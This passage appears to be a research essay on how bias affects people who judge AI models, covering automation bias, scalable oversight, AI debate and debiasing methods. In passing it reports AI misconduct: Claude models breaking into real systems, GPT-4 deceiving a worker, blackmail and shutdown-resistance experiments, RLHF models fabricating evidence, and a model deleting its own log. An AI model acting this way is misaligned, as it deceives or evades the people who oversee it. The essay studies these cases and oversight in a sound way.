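In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that people did not make fewer errors when they had a partner, when the screen displayed a reminder to "verify", or when their instructions required them to check every prompt. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

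That last failure matters most for evaluators who rely on automated searches. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed some cases, and a reader had no suspicious result to question in those cases. Evaluators can read a flagged transcript if they doubt the flag, but nothing similar prompts them to read an unflagged one.

Still, the students with the aid gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. Evaluators can't read millions of transcripts, so giving up automated graders would probably make things worse. Evaluators also lack perfectly accurate gauges like the ones the students had. If a grader and a tired human reader disagree about a transcript, the grader may well be right, and deferring to it is an error only if the evaluator had good evidence against it.

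### When the quick judgement is alarm

Fear can be as automatic as trust. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found that people thought accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, although diseases killed roughly fifteen times as many. People judged by how easily examples came to mind (the availability heuristic), and accidents are more vivid and get more news coverage. In the same way, one dramatic transcript could make a model's behaviour seem common. But Roy-Stang and Davies note that availability can also make people underestimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster, since nobody can remember one.

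People also use their feelings about a thing to judge its risks, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that people who read that a technology had large benefits tended to judge it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Dislike can have the opposite effect, so an evaluator who finds a model creepy may judge it more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

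In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that safety researchers are prone to false alarm when they study scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users don't share. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers treated this as a new phrase. They rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

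Some of the AI examples are also less impressive when described in full. GPT-4 became notorious for deceiving a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee in a scenario that put it under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The experiment showed that a model could blackmail someone, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

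A menacing story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. If a model has conflicting instructions to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working, researchers may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with a model that has instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if it wavered between the desserts, though the conflict has the same form. Running both versions would show how much of the behaviour depends on the frightening subject.

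They also suspect motivated reasoning, because many of these researchers belong to a close community that already expects powerful AI soon. This is again an argument about motives, and they don't measure how often researchers misread their results. The same suspicion could apply to sceptics who have publicly called the danger exaggerated.

Later events have weakened part of the case. The paper compares models to actors, whose crimes on stage reveal little about what they would do elsewhere. But in the hacking incidents of 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during what their instructions described as a simulation. A model playing a part can still do damage if its tools are real. Evaluators still need control conditions to learn what caused the behaviour and how often to expect it.

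Another reply is that false alarms are cheaper than missed dangers. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it is better only when

99p < 1 − p,

which means that p must be below 1%. Someone who thinks the model is 95% likely to be safe should then still oppose its release.

This is a good argument for acting cautiously, but it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous. If an evaluator thinks the risk is 5% but reports 20% to be careful, the people deciding on the release may add a safety margin to a number that already includes one. False alarms can also reduce trust. After the psychologist Herbert Terrace published his negative results on ape language, funders abandoned the field. People who have heard several false alarms about AI may similarly ignore a correct one.

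### A familiar model and an odd transcript

Suppose an evaluator has worked with a model for months and likes it. In one transcript, the model is tidying a folder and deletes a log of its own actions. The evaluator thinks the deletion is harmless because the model is always tidy. Is the evaluator making any of these errors?

Users who quickly judge that a model's deletion of a file was harmless may be right. Months of use are a good way to learn a model's habits, and the model may delete every file of that type. But these users would have had less practice at recognising concealment, because the model may never have attempted it or they may never have discovered it.

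If the evaluator changes their mind after reading the log and working out what the model was doing, they had overtrusted a quick impression. If they called the deletion harmless because an automated grader had passed it, or because the model had described it as routine, the likelier problem is automation bias. Hiding the grader's verdict and the model's description would show whether the evaluator still reaches the same conclusion.

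Wishful thinking is harder to detect, but a colleague could test for it by showing the evaluator a similar transcript under the name of a model they dislike. If the evaluator now finds the deletion suspicious, their attitude to the model is affecting their judgement. The test wouldn't distinguish motivated reasoning from simple liking, which can colour an impression without any effort to defend the model. A reader with no attachment to the model would avoid both, but might also know less about its habits and find an innocent deletion sinister.

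The ape researchers had the same difficulty. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised Washoe like a child, so they knew her well but were also inclined to see her at her best. Terrace had high hopes too, and once imagined his chimpanzee, Nim, interpreting for wild apes in Africa. But he recorded Nim's sessions, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. The evaluator could likewise count how often the model deletes logs that show a mistake and how often it deletes logs that don't.

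## Experiments on people judging AI systems

Researchers have also measured how well people judge AI systems' answers. In most of these experiments, people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, and the researchers, who know the correct answer, count the mistakes. Participants usually know that the AI can be wrong but tend to accept its wrong answers anyway. Even so, they would sometimes have scored higher by accepting every answer.

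### Checking a model that is usually right

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise AI models that are more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of simple ways to do this. In the first, 192 people recruited online each got four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could have known the answers. They guessed alone, questioned an OpenAI model and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on a typical question. They could not look anything up elsewhere. They were told that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

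People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time.

Before questioning the model, half of the participants read an argument it had written for each of the two answers, which made them defer to it less. Someone who began at 50% would typically have ended about 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Those who read the arguments also did better when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling people about a £6 bonus for good questioning had no clear effect either.

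Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had previously got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model happened to give the correct answer. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. These methods take skill, but they would be much less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or lied competently.

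Participants also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, Frederick's set of puzzles that includes the bat and ball problem. Their scores did not predict how well they judged the model's answers, although their skill with numbers weakly did (a correlation of 0.25). Each person had only four questions, so luck strongly affected individual results and the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the study gives no reason to choose evaluators for their ability to resist trick questions.

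These results are less encouraging than those of Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people with a chat model beat both the model and unaided people on difficult questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, people whose final answer was correct had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

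The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody examines the model's reasoning. It stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The message counts are weak evidence that participants used this strategy, because a hard question probably leads to both a longer conversation and more mistakes. On questions about reading passages, the number of messages made no difference.

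The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question. They first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read an answer by GPT-4 and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

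The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. This may be because the lists were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer while researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research was of some use. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which the last 39 freelancers could earn, did not prevent the rise in confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this rise to confirmation bias. They suspect that finding support for any claim in the answer made people surer of its conclusion. A wrong answer can contain many true claims, and so can a developer's argument that an unsafe model is safe. An evaluator who checks such an argument line by line might therefore become more confident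 in its false conclusion.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied two to three times as much. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50% and 58%. It is reasonable to suspect that seeing the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but ten people are too few to show this. In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) warn that their failure to find a benefit is little evidence about scalable oversight beyond the simple methods they tried.

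### Easy puzzles and a confident chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind, whose answers they could check in their heads. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

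People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they ignored it.

The chatbot also made people more confident. On average, people working alone were 65% confident in their answers, and people with the chatbot were 77% confident. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, the second group must have solved about 51% of the puzzles. Their accuracy was therefore about 5 points higher than the first group's, and their confidence was about 12 points higher.

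Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They propose that AI is a "System 3" alongside Kahneman's two. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants still did this under time pressure and when they received both payment and feedback.

The experiments show clearly that people accept wrong answers from a chatbot, but they don't show that those people have stopped thinking. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that already tempts most people. Someone who has thought of ten cents as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and then reads the same answer from the chatbot, may feel that they have checked it. Automation bias could explain much of the rest. It isn't clear what a third system adds to these explanations, especially one outside the head.

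People who enjoyed effortful thinking, or scored higher on an intelligence test, were better at resisting the wrong answers. The reflection test in the oversight study gave a different result, probably because careful thought is enough to work out the price of a ball but not to judge a Lojban sentence. An evaluator judging a claim about advanced biology or the model's own motives is often closer to the Lojban case.

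### Letting two models argue

If people trust a one-sided answer too much, they might judge better after hearing the other side. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent was looking for flaws.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could gain an advantage through style. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then had the arguments of one side, either the truthful side or the other, rewritten to be longer, heavier in jargon, more fallacious, or more likely to anchor the judge on early information.

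Each of 369 people judged one debate. Rewriting a side's arguments in one of four styles moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with the largest for length, but too few people saw each style for any estimate to be statistically significant alone. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their appeal may have been legitimate.

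The 8.6-point figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI judges and kept a rewritten debate only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The human judges also did little better than chance overall, which suggests that these were close cases in which a small influence could decide the verdict. But the debaters were told to use four known tricks, and a model that had learned to win debates through training might find more effective ones.

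Among people who read a rewritten debate, only 30% could identify the manipulated side after giving their verdict, even though there were only two sides. Those who identified it had chosen it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but some people may have called the manipulated side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order seems to have influenced judges even more than style did, but each story had a fixed order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. The pair in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

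Debate can be open to manipulation and still lead to more accurate judgements than hearing one side. In an experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage with people who already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, said how confident they were, and then questioned either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy acting as an adviser. The adviser argued for the correct answer half of the time.

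Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with the adviser. For sceptics it was 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. When the adviser argued against a judge's correct verdict, the judge abandoned it in about half of the sessions.

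Debate also made the judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing the adviser. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after hearing the adviser.

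The comparison is kind to debate in one respect. A real model would choose its own answer instead of arguing for a random one, and a good model would usually be right. The published figures show that judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser had been right 75% of the time, and the judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been

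0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%.

This is slightly better than the 70% they achieved after debates. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they would by consulting a modern model that chose its own answer.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, however, because the overseer's job is to catch the model when it is wrong. Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison (some of the figures are calculated from the published results):

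| What people judged | Right without the AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban questions, with a chat model | 55% | 82% | 38% |
| COVID-19 claims, with a single adviser | 61% | 84% | 37% |
| Trick puzzles, with an optional chatbot | 46% | 71% | 32% |

In all three experiments, people did worse with a wrong AI than with no AI. The questions the model got wrong in the first experiment may have been harder, but in the other two the researchers decided at random when the AI would be wrong. An AI that was right 95% of the time would greatly raise people's average accuracy, but they might still accept most of its mistakes. That trade-off would be worthwhile in ordinary office work, but not for an evaluator relying on an automated grader to find the rare transcript that matters.

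### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The errors in those experiments were either ordinary mistakes or ones the researchers had requested. Training a model on human ratings might also teach it to make errors that people don't notice, because an answer that only looks right can earn the same rating as a correct one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then judged answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

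The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. In the reading task, the trained models invented evidence or quoted selectively from the passages. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

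Later work has weakened the conclusion that normal training teaches models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that in roughly 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that assigned the rewards wasn't given the passage either. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

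When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one version of the reading task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The newer model seems to have mattered too, because when the researchers put the faults back, it learned little but its accuracy no longer fell as its rewards rose. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

Evaluators in a hurry accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, and that result is still informative about people, however the models came to write as they did. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often developers produce such models by accident. The sycophantic GPT-4o is a better example of such an accident, since OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval.

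### Impressions formed through use

People can also misjudge an AI system that they have used for some time. In 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

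The programmers had just done the work themselves, and their judgements were not snap ones. But they had to guess how long the same task would have taken them without AI.

In February 2026, METR reported that AI had probably begun to speed such programmers up, but that its newer data could not show by how much, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. The earlier finding of a slowdown is therefore out of date. The mistaken estimates are still a reason for caution about Anthropic's reliance on its staff's day-to-day use, because METR's programmers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. However, there were only 16 of them, and a larger speed-up would be easier to notice.

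People may trust a system more if they help shape it. In Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 12 people in Britain each helped build an AI agent to express their preferences about home energy. They corrected the agent's description of them, compared its answers with their own in a few scenarios, and refined it when the answers differed too much. At the end, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented them well.

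Fell then compared the agents' answers with their owners' in new scenarios. Some agents agreed with their owners almost every time and others almost never. The agents were never neutral, though the people sometimes were. One scenario involved charging electric cars more slowly when there was little renewable power. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the owner was against.

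Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine", because people watched their agents improve on the scenarios they tried but couldn't see how the agents would do on others. This is plausible, but no comparison group received an agent without helping to build it, and 12 people are too few to measure an effect. Some of the disagreement may also come from the people, whose views on unfamiliar questions can change from one week to the next. In safety evaluation, the closest parallel would be a team that adjusts a model's instructions until the model behaves well on their tests, and then trusts it in situations they haven't tried.

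A model's stated reasons can also appeal to people more than its conclusions do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and three AI advisers. One adviser shared the person's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. People preferred this adviser 40% of the time, somewhat more than the one-third expected by chance. But they were more cautious when the AI would have more control, rejecting all three advisers in 38% of choices when the adviser would act for them, compared with 12% when they would only consult it. The experiment measured preference, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that people would misjudge a model whose reasoning they liked.

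### Would safety researchers do better?

Most of the people in these experiments were online volunteers, students or freelancers. Safety researchers know more about how models fail, and many have practice at catching a model in a contradiction, which was the most successful approach in the first oversight study. They should do better where this knowledge applies, but it may help less when a model can answer more questions about the subject than they can. Recchia and colleagues tried to imitate that situation by choosing obscure questions.

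Most of the tasks also had a known answer, so the error rates for a detective story or a question about surgery don't apply to judgements that a model is safe. The errors might still arise in the same way, for example when people treat support for one claim as support for the whole answer.

Safety evaluators also start from a different position than participants in the oversight studies, who knew that the model was usually right and so had good reason to defer to it. Evaluators are supposed to be suspicious, so they might make the opposite mistake and reject good evidence. Recchia and colleagues still expect deference to be a problem, because an evaluator can guess that a model will claim to be aligned, may already think highly of its abilities, and may work for an organisation that would welcome a finding that it is safe. The researchers did not test this, and it would be worth testing with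 working evaluators.

None of these experiments asked safety researchers for a quick verdict on a model and then checked whether it was right. Auditing games come closest, but they test investigations rather than first impressions. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a model with a hidden objective that other researchers can use. An experimenter could give safety researchers either a model of this kind or an ordinary one, and ask for a verdict and a confidence rating after five minutes and again after a day. With enough models and researchers, this would show how often the confident early verdicts were right, and whether a day's work corrected the wrong ones or only made people more confident in them.

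## Methods that try to improve the individual judge

Kahneman had studied errors of judgement for around forty years when he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, yet he admitted in it that his intuitions were about as prone to overconfidence as ever. He had become better at recognising situations in which mistakes are likely, but had made more progress with other people's mistakes than with his own. An evaluation team therefore shouldn't expect a slide about confirmation bias to help much. Some other methods have better support, though the evidence comes mostly from students, managers and volunteer forecasters.

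### Knowing about biases

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015) write in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* that people often detect in others biases they miss in themselves. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that the blind spot was at least as large in people with greater cognitive ability. They also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. An evaluator who readily admits to being biased may therefore see themselves more accurately without judging the model any more accurately.

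Jonah Lehrer reported this research in the New Yorker under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects the headline's claim. West and colleagues wrote that most biases are less common among cognitively able people, and that the bias blind spot is an exception.

Evaluators are better at criticising other people than themselves, so they could try to use this blind spot by asking, "If a rival company had published this verdict on this evidence, what would I object to?" This could expose a weak argument that they had found convincing, but it would not supply any missing evidence.

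### Thinking harder

Having time to think helps, as the study by Lawson and colleagues showed, but telling people to slow down does little to improve their judgement. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) asked some resident physicians to diagnose written cases quickly and others to be careful and reflective. The careful group took longer, but both groups were right about 45% of the time.

Soll and colleagues plausibly argue that to correct a faulty intuition, people have to stop and reflect, but they also need to know the right rule and how to apply it. Paying people can make them "think harder but not smarter". In an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), people who were paid for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on a reliable formula with their own ideas, and they did worse than people who weren't paid. Similarly, having to explain a decision to others helps mainly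 when people already know how to reach a better answer.

People can also think hard about too few things. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The students then saw a master list and ticked about 15 objectives on average, but they had listed only half of these themselves. When the researchers later asked people why they had missed so many, some said they hadn't tried hard enough, but about half said they had concentrated on one kind of objective and overlooked the others.

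An evaluator therefore does better to ask "Which calculation would answer this, and have I done it?" than "Have I thought about this enough?" The first question would lead someone impressed by 50 passes out of 50 to work out how high the true failure rate could still be. Asking it helps counter attribute substitution and trust in small samples, but an evaluator can do the calculation correctly and still have tested for the wrong danger.

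### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed a more specific instruction. They argued that many biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence and one on how people test an impression of someone's personality.

In the first experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students without special instructions found the study that agreed with them more convincing and became more extreme in their views. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. The bias largely disappeared in a third group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same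 way if it had produced the opposite result.

In the second experiment, participants chose questions to find out whether someone was, for example, an extravert. People tend to choose questions that an extravert would answer yes to. Drawing participants' attention to the possibility that the person was an introvert led to more balanced questions than asking them to be fair did. People who want to be fair usually think they already are, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

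An evaluator could check a test that a model has passed by imagining the opposite result. They would first write down their conclusion and the result that supports it. They would then imagine that the model had failed the same test and list the objections they would have raised, perhaps that the prompts were unrealistic, the sample was small or the grader had a bug. Finally, they would check which of these objections also apply to the pass. The exact question is "If the model had failed, would I trust this test as much as I do now?" An evaluator who finds a model alarming can likewise ask whether they would trust a test the model failed as much if it had passed.

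Considering the opposite addresses confirmation bias and part of motivated reasoning, because the judge holds welcome and unwelcome results to the same standard. It does little about evidence that nobody has collected. Lord and colleagues measured judgements made during the experiment, so their study does not show whether people keep considering the opposite without a prompt.

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) found that writing down reasons why an answer might be wrong made people's confidence somewhat more realistic, while writing down reasons in its favour did not. Someone else can also give the opposing reasons. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues deferred less to a model after reading arguments for both answers.

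Asking people for more arguments against a judgement can strengthen their belief in it. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people who knew how a historical conflict had ended to list other ways it could have turned out. People who had to list ten thought the real outcome more inevitable than people who had to list two, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten and inferred that there weren't many. An evaluator who struggles to reach a quota of ten objections might similarly conclude that the verdict is sound, so two or three serious objections are a safer target.

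For numerical judgements, a person can make an estimate, assume it is wrong, make a second estimate on that basis and average the two. Soll and colleagues report that averaging two of one's own guesses typically improves accuracy about half as much as averaging one's guess with another person's. The method takes very little effort, but both guesses come from the same person and can share the same mistake.

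### Imagining that the model has failed

Gary Klein popularised the premortem in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A postmortem looks for the causes of a failure that has happened, while a premortem looks for the causes of one that people only imagine. The textbook chapter *The premortem* describes the usual procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
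3. Everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. People take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

In a safety evaluation, the announcement in the second step would become "Suppose this model caused serious harm within six months; what did we miss?" To answer, people have to look for things they haven't seen, which works against Kahneman's "What you see is all there is". They also have permission to voice doubts. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns, and a previously silent member revealed that it wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field.

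Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. *The premortem*, however, reports that people in the study who treated the event as certain came up with about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons, but people often repeat the figure as a finding about accuracy.

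Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later tested the premortem by having 178 students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic in one of five ways. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That may be reasonable if the solutions are good, but an evaluation team could regain its confidence by writing "add a monitor" beside each danger before anyone had checked whether the monitor worked.

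*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) describes a small experiment with 53 students in which a premortem also lowered confidence. The effect was large (d = 0.81), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, so an evaluator without a team could still try it.

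Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The quality of the reasons they come up with matters more, and the best evidence on that comes from an experiment by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which *The premortem* also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They were also better at finding the unlikely but serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is close to what a safety evaluation needs, but the experiment had only about twenty teams.

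*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), a master's thesis, had more mixed results. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military review, and took no longer. In a second experiment, with 72 people, imagining the worst case produced about as many reasons and solutions as a premortem. In a third, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

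Listing many reasons why a project might fail does not always change what people do. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels, but few teams made their games simpler.

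*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a similar result from four experiments with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but they were no more likely to try to improve their results. They also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Evaluators might blame a reckless user or the developer's refusal to give them access. Asking "what did we miss?" directs them back to their own work, but nobody knows whether that wording is enough to stop them from blaming outside causes.

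A premortem doesn't show how likely any of the failures is. A team could easily think of 18 ways a safe model might have caused harm, so having 18 reasons is hardly evidence that the model is dangerous. The reasons are more useful as ideas for tests. A team worried about false alarms can also reverse the exercise by asking, "Suppose we held this model back and it turned out to be harmless. What did we misread?"

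### An hour of training

The methods so far need somebody to remember to use them, whereas training is meant to change how people judge without being prompted. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two kinds of training with funding from a research agency of the American intelligence services. The first was a 30-minute video that explained three biases and how to reduce them. The second was a computer game of about an hour in which players searched for a missing neighbour or investigated a crime. The game led players into the same biases, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been and problems to practise on.

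People took a test before the training, another straight afterwards and a third online two or three months later. In the first experiment 243 people completed the training session and 196 the last test, and in the second, which covered other biases, 238 and 192. These are the effects on four of the six biases, measured in d from the first test:

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, months later | Video, at once | Video, months later |
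|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Judging probability by similarity | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects for an hour's work, and much of the improvement lasted. The blind spot shrank a lot, but that is probably the least useful result, given what West and colleagues found. In the first experiment, the video taught people to recognise and name biases better than the game did, but the game reduced their biases more. This fits Kahneman's experience that knowledge alone does little, and Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game reduced bias more because it gave people feedback and practice.

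The main weakness is that there was no untrained group, so part of the improvement in both groups could have come from taking similar tests three times. Practice wouldn't easily explain why the game group improved more than the video group.

The game taught people about three forms of confirmation bias. Two months later, they had also improved on three forms that it hadn't taught (d = 0.65). This is limited evidence that the training carries over to new tasks, because people still knew they were answering a psychologist's questions. Kahneman has objected that training may teach people to correct a bias when something reminds them of it, and that real decisions contain no such reminder.

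Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tried to answer this objection at a French business school. Students signed up for the game, which the school advertised as a way to improve managerial decisions. Before or after playing, they had to decide in an ordinary class whether a motor-racing team should enter a race, with no hint that the exercise was connected to the game. It was a slightly modified version of Carter Racing, a teaching case by Brittain and Sitkin (1988) that mirrors the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after lifting off in cold weather.

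The case made racing look profitable. One graph showed the temperatures at which the engine had failed, with no clear pattern. Another showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold that day. Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the last 11 days.

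This is a fall of 13 percentage points, or 19% of the original rate (the paper's summary gives 29%, which is not the raw difference). The effect is useful for a single session, but most trained students still made the worse choice. The students also picked their own training dates, so the keener or more careful ones might have trained early. Sellier and colleagues checked for this by comparing only students who played within three days of the case. Among those 94 students, 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race, so early sign-up probably doesn't explain the result.

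Another difficulty is that the cautious choice was the correct one, so students who had merely become more cautious would also have done better. The training did make students less confident in their decisions, but their written reasons suggest that they also looked harder for evidence against racing. A second case in which caution was the mistake would show more convincingly whether the training improved their judgement or only made them more cautious.

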